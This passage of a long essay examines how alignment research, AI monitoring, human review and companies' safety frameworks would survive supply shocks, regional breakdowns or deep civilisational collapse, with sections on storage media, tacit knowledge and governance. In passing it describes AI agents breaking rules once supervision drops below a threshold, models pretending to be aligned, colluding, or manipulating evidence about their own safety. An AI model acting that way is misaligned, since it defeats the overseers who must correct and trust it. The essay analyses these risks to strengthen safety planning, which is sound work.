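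The commenter then reconsidered, suggesting that it might be better to keep the capability knowledge because people need reasonably good models to do meaningful alignment work. This assumes that computing power is what limits AI. A society with good algorithms but few chips could study small, well-made models for decades while it rebuilt its factories. If it rebuilt the factories first and rediscovered the algorithms later, it might go from useless models to dangerous ones in a few years. But a society that kept its algorithms would probably reach dangerous AI sooner, so keeping them would help only if people used those decades for safety research.

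The losses are also likely to be unequal by the time people can build very capable AI again. A collapse might at first destroy more capability knowledge than safety knowledge, because chip-making depends on so many specialists. But people would have to recover that capability knowledge before they could build very capable AI, and they could build it without recovering any knowledge of how to make it safe.

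### How long records last

Most alignment research exists only in digital form. Solid-state drives and memory sticks store each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away when the power is off. The industry standard requires a consumer drive at the end of its rated life to hold data for one year without power, though a lightly used drive may last much longer. The magnetic patterns on hard disks last longer, but the moving parts may not work after decades in storage.

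Estimates of how long tape lasts vary. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology* states that tapes and hard drives degrade within decades, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Microsoft Unveils Glass Storage That Could Preserve Data for 10,000 Years*, states that they last a decade or two. Manufacturers advertise up to thirty years for modern tape. Microsoft has an interest in making tape look bad, but even thirty years is too short for a deep collapse.

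| Medium | Likely life without upkeep | Basis for the estimate | Needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash drives | A few years | Known leakage of charge | Working computer |
| Hard disks | Possibly decades | Experience with old drives | Working computer, perhaps a repair laboratory |
| Magnetic tape | 10 to 30 years | Industry figures | Matching tape drive and computer |
| CDs | Perhaps 50 years | Rough estimate in a forum post | Disc drive and computer |
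| Good paper | 500 years or more | Surviving old books | Eyes and the right language |
| Microfilm | Centuries | Ageing tests | Lens and light |
| Archival film | 500 to 1,000 years | Ageing tests | Lens for text; scanner and computer for coded data |
| Glass | 10,000 years | Ageing tests | Microscope, camera, computer and machine learning |

Paper is the only medium on the list that has already lasted as long as its estimated lifespan. Some printed books from the fifteenth century are still readable, but many have disappeared, and libraries usually looked after the ones that survived.

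Glass has the longest estimate by far. In Microsoft's method, a laser makes tiny marks in hundreds of layers inside a piece of glass two millimetres thick. Nobody has waited 10,000 years to see how the marks hold up, so the researchers heated the glass to speed up the ageing. The usual calculation is

k = A × e^(−E / (R × T)),

where k is the rate at which the marks fade, T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant, and A and E depend on the material. Researchers measure k at several high temperatures, work out A and E, and then calculate k at room temperature. The result is only reliable if the marks fade by the same process when cold as when hot. It also says nothing about whether someone will drop the glass or build a house on it.

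In February 2026 Microsoft Research announced that the method also works in borosilicate, the ordinary glass used in oven doors. It had previously needed pure fused silica, which few companies make. Black (2026), in *Project Silica*, gives the capacity of a piece of the cheaper borosilicate as 2 terabytes, compared with 4.8 for fused silica. If the fused silica piece can hold about 2 million books, as Abdullahi reports, the borosilicate piece can hold roughly 800,000, far more than the whole alignment literature. Black, who directed the project, told a Library of Congress meeting in March that the research had ended in 2025 and that the laser was the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product.

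Reading the glass would be the bigger difficulty after a collapse. The reading device photographs the glass through a microscope, and a machine-learning model turns the images back into data. People would therefore need machine learning before they could read a warning about it. Such a model is far simpler than a dangerous one, so people might still read the warning in time, but nobody could study it during the centuries of rebuilding before then.

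A printed archive would be manageable. A selection of 10,000 alignment papers averaging 20 pages would fill 400 volumes of 500 pages, or a few bookcases. At three cents a page, each set would cost about $6,000 to print.

### What weapons designers could not write down

Even a complete library would lack some of what its authors knew. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi studied this problem in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which covers a field with extensive records and very strong reasons to preserve its knowledge. The study also appears as a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

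They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and store, from tacit knowledge, which people have not fully put into words and perhaps cannot. Most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't explain how they do it, and children learn by trying. Such skills die out if nobody practises them or teaches them to someone younger. Explicit knowledge that is widely stored cannot be lost, they write, "barring social catastrophe". A deep collapse would be such a catastrophe, and it could destroy both kinds of knowledge.

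Their historical evidence comes from Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. When it opened in 1943, the physicist Robert Serber could explain the idea of the bomb to new staff in five lectures. The physicist Eugene Wigner had advised a friend not to join because he thought the design work would be too easy. The first plans were for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Parts that had looked simple on paper took enormous effort to make. The laboratory hired an entomologist because biologists were good at handling tiny samples. In a later article for The Independent, the sociologists concluded that technological skill had mattered as much as knowledge of nuclear physics.

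They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still relied on what they called judgment. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the whole country had about fifty good designers. Another had tried to write a secret textbook containing everything a designer knew, but gave up because, he said, "It's too dynamic."

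Several countries built nuclear weapons without American staff, which seems to count against this argument. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that even the Soviet Union and Britain, which both began by trying to reproduce an American design, had to reinvent much of it. They call their evidence suggestive, not conclusive. Later builders knew the task was possible, could borrow skills from civilian industry and might find a simpler design. MacKenzie and Spinardi claim only that if nobody designed nuclear weapons for about two generations, people could build them again, but this would be more like reinventing them than copying them.

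The same would be true of AI capability, so losing some tacit knowledge would be welcome. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge as one factor that would make nuclear disarmament harder to reverse. Forgetting how to run a giant training cluster would likewise delay a second attempt at advanced AI. But the delay would end once engineers relearned the skill, and they would have strong commercial reasons to do so.

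### Remaking Fogbank

An organisation can lose a skill in less than two generations, and without a collapse. From the 1970s to 1989 a plant in Tennessee made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for American nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more of it. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported in March 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had left. The plant was gone too, apart from a small pilot plant for test batches.

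The agency had recognised the danger at the start. It planned to open a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime and develop a substitute, but did none of this effectively. The new plant started about a year late. The agency spent $69 million on the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

The agency denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In a statement that appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the ordinary difficulty of restarting a complex process. The Center itself thought that poor planning and bad management mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained staff, and GAO's account gives that view a good deal of support. But even the agency accepted that the retirement of experienced staff had made the work harder.

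The batches failed because the new plant purified its ingredients better than the original plant had. The original process had left a certain impurity in the material, and a later production step depended on it. Nobody had written this down because nobody had known it. Once engineers understood the problem, they added the impurity on purpose. The old staff could not have explained the impurity's role, though they might have passed on the habit that made the process work.

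### Alignment skills that could disappear

Much alignment work would survive well on paper. Mathematical arguments, written principles for a model's behaviour, test questions and accounts of past failures are already explicit. A patient reader who knew the language could follow them two centuries later.

Training and testing are much more like weapons design. Researchers learn which training tricks work, which odd results to worry about and when a reassuring test result is probably wrong. They learn much of this by working with more experienced colleagues. Weapons designers adjusted their computer programs after nuclear tests, and one told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a program would sometimes give the right answer without anyone knowing why. Similarly, alignment researchers can see that a model behaves well without knowing why. After a collapse, they would also have no new models to check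 their judgment against.

Fogbank's impurity may have a parallel in training data. A model's good behaviour could depend on some feature of its data that developers never noticed, such as thousands of patient explanations on one old forum. Successors who followed the published method with a cleaner set of texts might get a model that behaves worse. This is speculation, but developers do not understand their models well enough to rule it out. The engineers who remade Fogbank had a pilot plant, some records and government funding through years of mistakes, all of which successors might lack after a collapse.

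Small fields are especially easy to lose. Suppose that n people have a particular skill and each has an independent chance v of surviving a disaster. The chance that at least one of them survives is

1 − (1 − v)^n.

If one person in a hundred survives, a skill that 500 people share has a 99% chance of surviving in at least one of them. For a skill that only 20 people share, the chance is 18%. The same death rate can therefore eliminate many more of a small field's skills than a large one's, and alignment has always had far fewer people than AI engineering. These percentages also assume that deaths are independent, which they would not be in alignment, because much of the field works around San Francisco and London. A lone survivor would still have to find students and something for them to practise on.

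The effect of a regional breakdown would depend on the region. If East Asia collapsed, the world would lose much of its chip-making but keep most of its alignment researchers. A breakdown in North America and Britain would have roughly the opposite effect, while developers elsewhere went on releasing models. A supply shock wouldn't directly destroy anyone's skills, but a company short of chips might lay off its safety team and try to rebuild it ten years later. The United States had trouble resuming production of Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, after a gap of about that length.

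Institutions can prevent some of this loss while they last. A Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) magazine about knowledge describes a research centre that preserves old weapons work, as well as new ways of teaching that work. Such programmes need salaries, classrooms and a state that still wants the weapons.

### Reasons to expect recovery

Several people who replied to MacAskill were more hopeful. One agreed that any single drive soon fails but pointed out that a few gigabytes of papers cost almost nothing to copy. The information can outlast the drives if people keep copying it to newer devices, just as DNA outlasts the people who pass it on.

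That reply is convincing for a supply shock and for the unaffected parts of the world in a regional breakdown. In a deep collapse, the copying would have to continue for generations after the factories closed. Suppose that a community moves its files to another drive every three years and succeeds 98% of the time. Over two centuries it has to do this about 67 times, and the chance that the files survive is

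0.98^67,

or about 26%. With five independent communities, the chance that at least one set survives rises to about 78%. But this assumes that they can still find working drives and computers in the second century. One printed set in a dry room would need no copying at all over the same period.

Another commenter thought that the setback might last less than a century, so books and some specialist hard drives could survive it anyway. They also suggested that the most important ideas behind AI would fit into a small book, if its readers were willing to do a lot of tedious work. That seems plausible, but such a book would mainly cover capability. Serber's five lectures were a small book of this kind, and 3,000 people then had to turn them into a bomb. Alignment would be harder to condense as long as nobody has solved it, because a short book could only describe what people had tried and how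 it went wrong, though that would still be valuable.

Matt Putz argues that a successor civilisation would pay to recover old knowledge, and he thinks it would be especially likely to succeed once it was close to building advanced AI itself. His argument applies to any collapse that people recover from. But the money would go first to profitable knowledge. An investor might pay far more for the design of a better chip than for a paper on how models deceive their testers. Putz adds that the new civilisation would know early on that its predecessor had built something like AGI, which might make governments more careful even if every technical paper had been lost.

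Peter Salib argues that people might rediscover alignment methods along with capability methods. This could happen even if no records survived. Reinforcement learning from human preferences makes a chatbot more polite and much more useful, so a company two hundred years from now would have a commercial reason to reinvent it.

Other kinds of safety work have less commercial value. A developer can sell a model without knowing how to detect hidden goals, examine its internal calculations or test whether it behaves differently when watched. Successors might invent these methods only after an accident, or perhaps several. Rediscovery would therefore protect them poorly unless the profitable methods were enough for very capable systems.

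### The archives that exist

MacAskill recommends printing the main alignment ideas on paper, microfilm or etched metal and storing copies in many places. A commenter asked whether printing AI safety papers was a dumb idea, and MacAskill answered that it could be very valuable for its low cost. Someone else suggested keeping a yearly record of the most important papers.

The 2022 proposal *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* suggests sending "alignment backup kits" to people around the world, with small grants to hide them somewhere safe. The author offered some seed money. A basic kit would contain only existing research, while an advanced one would let people keep adding to the archive long after a collapse. The proposal recommends a mixture of storage media, since each has different weaknesses.

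People have proposed much more preservation work than they have done. At the time of the post, the open research group EleutherAI was working on a dataset of alignment research, mainly to train language models that could help researchers. The dataset is now online, but it depends on servers. One of MacAskill's commenters had made a downloadable archive but had not updated it for a couple of years. A reader of the 2022 post had printed several copies of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a collection of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays mostly about clear thinking, in the hope that one would survive a catastrophe. Other readers discussed stainless steel, which resists rust but might not keep fine lettering for centuries, and etched glass, which can break.

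The best-known long-term software archive is the GitHub Arctic Code Vault. In 2020 GitHub, a site where programmers share code, stored 21 terabytes of public software on reels of archival film in a former coal mine on Svalbard, far north of mainland Norway. Most of the code is printed as patterns that a computer has to decode, along with a guide that people can read through a lens. The snapshot covers public projects that were active as of that February. It must contain a great deal of machine-learning software but very little alignment research, most of which was written later or never published as code. The vault therefore probably makes the imbalance between the two kinds of knowledge slightly worse.

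Microsoft Research lists the film *Superman*, music for a vault under the ice, and a collection of pictures, sounds and languages that students helped put together among the things stored so far on Microsoft's glass. The glass has not yet held alignment papers, but there is no technical reason it could not.

None of these archives would help people against a hostile superintelligence, because it could dig up anything they buried. *Plan E for AI Doom* rejects buried records for this reason and recommends radio messages to other civilisations instead. Archives are useful only if the danger is a collapse and someone survives to read them.

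### Havens for researchers

An archive cannot hold tacit knowledge, so *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* also proposes saving the researchers. Organisers would buy land where farming or fishing could produce a surplus, stock it with food and have some people living there before the disaster. They would list the researchers to bring in and arrange their transport. At times of extreme danger, researchers would move early and go home if nothing happened. One reader thought keeping experts alive might matter as much as saving their papers, because newcomers might never pick up the intuitions that experts had built up over years.

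The small size of such a place would limit how much research it could do. If a haven of 1,000 people were no more productive than the Romans, only about 100 would be free from farming, including its nurses, builders and teachers. If a fifth of them did research, the haven would have 20 researchers. Better tools and seeds would free more people from farming, at least while the tools lasted. Admitting too many people would ruin everyone, so the haven would also have to turn some away, which would be hard according to the post.

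Another commenter worried that the plan might look bad and put off people who would otherwise help. In films, the privileged few who escape while everyone else dies are usually the villains. The author hoped the public would see the difference between rich people saving themselves and researchers trying to protect everybody's future, but hungry neighbours might not see it.

Twenty people could preserve mathematical theory and teach it to their children. Practical skills would fade much faster, because nobody could train frontier models to practise on. A haven with a few working computers could study small open-weight models for perhaps a decade or two. The haven would be most useful after a collapse lasting ten or twenty years, when the original researchers could still return to work. After two centuries, their descendants would have a good library but little practical skill.

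Nobody has announced that such a haven exists. The author warned in 2022 that publicity might do harm and that people should infer little from silence, so a small private one is possible. A cheaper approach would be to leave paper archives with monasteries, universities or island communities that have their own good reasons to last.

### Archives that also speed up AI

Records meant for safety could help people build dangerous AI sooner. Papers on alignment often explain how to train the models they study, and some safety methods make models more capable. In the example at the start, an archive improves the odds only if

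(extra share of safety work saved) × 50 > (extra share of capability work saved) × 40.

An archive that preserved an extra 10% of the safety work would spare successors five years of safety research. If it also preserved 12.5% of the capability work, they would reach dangerous AI five years earlier, which would cancel the benefit.

However, most of the capability knowledge in a safety archive would probably survive without the archive. Libraries all over the world have machine learning textbooks, and the vault in Svalbard has the code. A few hundred volumes on alignment would therefore probably preserve little capability work that would otherwise be lost. The objection is strongest after a collapse so severe that those volumes were among the few technical books left.

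Choosing which papers to keep could reduce the danger further, though some safety research is hard to separate from knowledge of how to train models. A future engineer can't judge a method for making models honest without knowing how those models were trained. Other records would reveal very little about how to build AI. For example, a plain account of the incident in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems, including what their developers had expected, would be useful to future governments and researchers, but nobody could train a model from it.

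## Which safety plans need the companies behind them to survive

Many safety plans, such as monitoring a model, work only while someone is carrying them out, even if papers describing them survive in a library for centuries. Defence in depth may therefore offer little protection if one company operates every layer, because the company's collapse could end them all at once.

### Safeguards that fail together

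Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far alignment techniques share the same weaknesses. Suppose ten techniques each fail a tenth of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If they always fail together, all ten fail one time in ten, so using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

Dung and Mai chose seven techniques and seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing. They then went through every combination, using published research and their own reasoning. They did no experiments and call the analysis exploratory. These are their failure modes:

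- Developers cannot or will not pay the "safety tax", which is whatever a safe system costs in money or performance.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
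- Models apply what they learned in alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

The cheapest techniques train a model on human ratings, on another AI's ratings or on the answers of a weaker supervisor. They have nearly the same weaknesses, and any of five conditions on the list could make all three fail. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals, avoids most of the conditions on the list but would probably be much less capable than ordinary models. Iterated amplification, in which people split hard tasks into easy ones for AI to learn, is expensive. The paper's table lists two weaknesses for it, though the text suggests it may have two more.

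The paper covers only techniques that make a system safe through its training or design. Dung and Mai set aside monitoring, testing and governance, which they consider promising extra layers because they work so differently. But all three depend on an institution that may stop operating. The paper does not discuss this eighth failure mode, so the reasoning about it below is inference.

Suppose that there is a 1% chance that a company stops working while its model keeps running. If the company has to operate all ten safeguards itself, the chance of losing all of them is at least 1%, however many more it adds. Now suppose that three of the ten are part of the model's training and therefore stay in its weights. If those three fail independently, the chance that the company stops and they all fail is

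0.01 × 0.1³,

or 1 in 100,000. If they always fail together, it is 1 in 1,000. The second figure is probably nearer the truth, because the safeguards that stay in the weights mostly come from the cheap training techniques that Dung and Mai found so similar. The safeguards most unlike them are the ones that need a working company.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three layers of safeguards. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse after release. These layers might fail for different technical reasons, but they all depend on OpenAI to run them.

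### Training for good behaviour

While training a model, a company needs many chips, people who can judge the results and someone to decide what good behaviour is. Anthropic, for example, sets this out in a published "constitution" for its models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a plan for managing catastrophic risks, includes using AI to look for training data or methods that don't fit the constitution.

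In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that engineers write in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on the rules. Such a system would need people who could write a convincing argument and others who could find its flaws.

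Once training ends, a model's good behaviour lasts without a developer but no longer adapts. Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. This help is harmless at first, but it could become dangerous if a new disease appears that relies on a similar bond. A developer that was still operating could retrain the model, but an abandoned copy would go on helping.

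A collapse would also put models in situations that their developers never trained them for. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a simple video game in which AI agents learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they ignored the coin and ran to the right. Dung and Mai think that all but one of their seven techniques are open to this kind of failure. A collapse would therefore make trained behaviour more likely to go wrong, and would remove the people who could correct it.

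### Monitoring and human review

Monitoring uses computing power for as long as a model runs. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write before they act. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

In a supply shock, a company would be tempted to cut that 20%. If it loses 9% of its chips each year, switching off such monitoring would make up for almost two years of losses. Customers would get faster service, and nothing would visibly go wrong that day. This is the safety tax from Dung and Mai's list, and a shortage makes people less willing to accept it.

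Monitoring based on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, requires chips, access to the weights, and specialists who know what the model's normal activity looks like. Anthropic plans to include interpretability in its regular checks of how its models behave. It also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development inside the company and have AI search them for problems. An army that seized a data centre might find the monitoring software but would probably lack those specialists.

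People still have to decide what to do about many of the warnings, and this work can fail suddenly. If ten reviewers can each handle 100 warnings a day and 950 arrive daily, the team keeps up. If one reviewer leaves, the backlog grows by 50 warnings a day, and after 100 days a new warning waits more than five days. If three leave, the wait after 100 days is more than a month. Managers could ignore minor warnings, but someone would first have to decide which ones were minor.

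Outside reviewers are even harder to replace. Anthropic requires them to be experts in testing dangerous AI, with no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships there. They should not depend entirely on AI companies for income. The company admits no well-established organisations do this sort of work. The few people who qualify would still be there after a chip shortage, but they might lose their funding in a financial crash.

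*Institutional AI* proposes a system that would rely almost entirely on constant supervision. Pierucci and colleagues doubt that training can control capable agents, and would add an electronic institution that watches agents as they work and rewards or punishes them. The aim is to make obeying the rules each agent's best choice. In a simple version, an agent obeys if

d × P > g,

where d is the chance of detection, P is the penalty and g is what the agent gains by breaking the rule. If P is 100 and g is 10, the agent obeys as long as d is above 10%. Supervision could decline from 50% to 11% without any change in behaviour, and then a small further decline would make breaking the rules worthwhile. The agents' good record until then would reassure everyone. Pierucci and colleagues present this as an addition to training, which is wise, because otherwise nothing would be left when the supervision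 stopped.

### The companies' safety frameworks

Companies use all this work to make decisions under their safety frameworks. The table shows who makes those decisions at three companies, and what each framework does not allow to go ahead until they have decided.

| Company | Who decides | What has to wait for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Relevant development and release decisions |
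| OpenAI | Company leaders, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group | Release of models with "High" capabilities; further development of "Critical" ones |
| Google DeepMind | The "appropriate governance function" | Outside release, and risky internal use, of models that reach certain capability levels |

Anthropic also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, shares the full version with at least 200 employees and hires outsiders about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures. Most of this depends on experienced staff and regular meetings, which would survive a supply shock but would be hard to keep going in a region without reliable power or wages.

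OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest rule for what happens when nobody knows how to make a model safe enough. If a model reaches a Critical level, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has had to apply this rule. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* confirmed this two weeks later and described stronger safeguards for the model's release. A company that had lost its safety staff could not have developed those safeguards, so its own rule would have required it to stop development.

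In principle, such rules fail safely because progress needs someone's approval. But they mostly cover new steps. None of the three frameworks requires a model already in use to be shut down when the people who approved it are gone, so it could keep serving users with nobody left to review that approval.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) devotes more space to safeguards than to who is responsible for them, and its section on governance is only a paragraph long. Its security measures may include teams that look for insider threats and staff who can respond to an incident at any hour. Covering one desk day and night takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement. An outsider would find it difficult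 to tell whether the people responsible were still there.

The frameworks also depend on what other companies do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic removed that general promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

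Anthropic has promised to meet a stricter standard if it is far ahead of its rivals. A regional breakdown might bring that promise into force if Anthropic survived and its rivals did not. However, Anthropic would need clear evidence about its rivals, and reliable news from laboratories in a region without power might take months to arrive.

Google DeepMind's approach could justify weaker protection at the companies that survived a collapse if unprotected models were still running around the world. When judging whether a release is safe enough, Google DeepMind may consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are. If similar models are already available with few safeguards, releasing another adds less risk.

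These documents also need regular revision. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, about one every four months. Google DeepMind issued four between May 2024 and April 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI said its *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach, but less than three months later it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Survivors could learn from a printed copy how a company thought about risk in a particular year, but they would need to write their own rules.

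### AI systems that do alignment research

The plan to have AI do alignment research depends on very capable models, and the frameworks describe some that might be capable enough. A model would meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research if, for example, it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold concerns AI research in general, and current evaluations focus on building better AI, but a model that met it could probably do a lot of alignment research too.

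This plan needs frontier models, chips to run many copies of them and a company willing to use those chips for safety. It also needs people who can tell whether the results are right. Anthropic warns that AI might by then produce much of the evidence about its own safety, and might be able to manipulate that evidence. If checking alignment research is not much easier than doing it, another of Dung and Mai's failure modes, the people checking it would have to be excellent researchers themselves.

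The plan could become more fragile as it succeeds. Suppose a company has 100 human alignment researchers, and its AI does as much work as another 900. If the AI stops, research falls to a tenth of what it was. But if the company had already cut its staff to the 20 people it needed to check the AI's work, research would fall to about a fiftieth, and those 20 might not have designed an experiment for years.

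A supply shock might help this plan, as it might help human researchers, because a company that could not train a larger model might give some of its existing chips to the AI systems working on alignment. But its managers could instead use those chips to serve paying customers or to search for more efficient ways of building powerful AI.

### Promises that last as long as the company

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models its staff use heavily, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The company wants to let researchers study old models and let some users return to them. It also gives the more speculative reason that models may have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

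Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights explicitly covers only the company's lifetime. Storing the files costs little, but someone has to keep copying them to new drives. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the promise would end just as the weights became one of the most valuable things its creditors could sell. The weights might well survive, but their new owner would have made no promise to preserve them.

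The weights a company promised to preserve could also become a danger. If the company's guards left and the drives remained, anyone who found the drives and had the right hardware could run a powerful model.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the company to its mission even when abandoning that mission would be profitable. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trustees elect a majority of the company's board and may not directly own its stock, while a company belonging to the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers need its approval.

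The Trust's power has no end date, although the arrangement can be amended. But it is a legal power. When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it was a Delaware trust whose members served one-year terms and elected their successors. If the members could not meet, they could not fill empty seats. If the courts closed, nobody could make a board accept the members' decisions, and whoever controlled the building and the electricity supply would matter more than they did.

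The founders' arrangement does include a rule for losing people. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their company for 90 days. If a disaster gave each of the seven an even chance of surviving, and their fates were independent, the chance of fewer than three surviving would be

(1 + 7 + 21) / 128,

or about 23%. The rule is probably there for resignations and ordinary deaths, but it shows that lawyers can plan for the loss of key people. A safety framework could contain something similar.

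### What happened when Character.AI failed

Character.AI, which ran an AI companion service, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism. Investors had once valued the company at over $1 billion, but it had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used the service.

Users had told these companions very private things, and a buyer might now want those conversations. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, about 3% of the earlier valuation. The sale still needed a court's approval. Character.AI announced that the service would keep running and that user data would move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

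For adult users, the service looked likely to continue, but under an owner they had not chosen. American bankruptcy law can allow a company to sell personal data in violation of its privacy policy if an independent ombudsman examines the sale and a court then approves it. A company's promise therefore still has some force after the company fails, but a judge may weigh it against creditors' needs.

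The process took about eight weeks and relied on a court, state officials and a buyer with money. A regional breakdown could remove all of them. Even in normal times, the failure of a frontier developer would be much harder to handle. A voluntary safety framework would not usually bind a buyer of the weights, and the highest bidder might plan to spend the least on monitoring.

### In defence of the companies

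Companies reasonably write these plans for the conditions they expect, since a global collapse is unlikely before the next revision and safety teams have more urgent things to do. Luke Kemp's estimate implies a chance of about 0.1% to 0.3% that one happens in the four months between versions of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic says its policy is "not designed to be comprehensive" because it wants to concentrate on the most important measures against catastrophic risks.

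It also seems odd to expect a framework to cover the end of the company that wrote it, because a company can't promise how its successors or people who break into its offices will behave. Those are mainly problems for governments, as long as governments still function.

Preparing for a collapse would also have drawbacks. A second safety team on another continent would need salaries and practice. Extra copies of the weights would give thieves more places to steal them from. A system that shut a model down whenever its operators disappeared might also shut it down during an ordinary network fault, or cut off a hospital that relied on it during the disaster.

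This is a good defence against the charge that the companies have neglected collapse. It is a weaker defence for neglecting ordinary business failure, which is far more common and requires some of the same preparations. Large American banks have to write plans, known as living wills, for how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. None of the three AI frameworks specifies who would monitor the models or guard the weights if the company went bankrupt. A plan for this would take fairly little work to write and would also help in the early months of a regional breakdown.

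### Which plans would fail safely

The table shows what would remain of each plan in the three reference cases. All the entries are inferences from what the plans need.

| Plan | Supply shock | Regional breakdown | Deep collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for good behaviour | Trained behaviour, with slower updates | Trained behaviour in existing copies, but no corrections from developers that failed | Trained behaviour in the few copies that still run |
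| Interpretability-based monitoring | Monitoring, if the company still pays for it | Monitoring at companies elsewhere; none on seized machines | Published methods |
| Human review | Most of the reviewers | Reviewers in other regions, probably with too many cases | Nothing |
| Company safety frameworks | The same rules and decision-makers, under pressure to relax | Working rules at surviving companies; elsewhere, only documents | Printed copies, if anyone made them |
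| AI that does alignment research | Research on existing chips | Research where chips and experts both survive | Earlier results, if someone stored them well |
| Promises to preserve weights | The promise and the weights | Perhaps the weights; the promise only if the company survives | Drives that nobody maintains |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The whole arrangement | Legal powers, if trustees and courts still work | Nothing |

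Trained behaviour degrades fairly safely because it stays with the model and becomes outdated gradually. Rules that require approval for new models also fail safely if people obey them, since development stops when nobody is left to give approval. AI systems that do alignment research would stop at about the same time as the frontier models they study. That would be a great loss to later researchers, but it would not release anything dangerous.

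Monitoring, human review and systems that rely on punishment can fail suddenly, for instance when someone else takes over the machines or a review team becomes too small to do its work. A company's promises can end as soon as the company closes, unless a court enforces them or a buyer honors them.

A regional breakdown would do far less harm overall than a deep collapse, but it could be more dangerous for these plans because a frontier model is most likely to keep running without its operator in a regional breakdown.

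Companies could reduce this risk by giving approvals an expiry date. For example, a company could require two safety officers in different countries to renew permission for its most dangerous model every month. If they could not be reached, the model would stop accepting new work after a warning period. The company would sometimes lose a few days of business because of a missed signature, so this would make sense only for models that would be seriously dangerous without supervision. Anyone who seized the machines might also be able to remove the requirement, but they would need to know how.

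## What happens to AI rules and agreements when states fail

When an AI company fails, a court can decide who gets its models and which promises the buyer has to keep. If the government fails too, there may be no court to do this. AI laws and treaties also rely on inspectors to visit data centres, customs officers to check shipments, judges to uphold fines, and intelligence agencies to look for anything undeclared. Agreements between rival countries also require each side to be able to check that the other is complying.

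### The officials behind the rules

The European Union already has such officials. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and require changes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, according to its guidance.

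These powers cover any company that offers models in the EU, wherever it is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But a company in California would have much less reason to obey if a regional breakdown cut it off from its European customers. The AI Office also has few experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030. An office of that size could lose much of its expertise if a few dozen people left.

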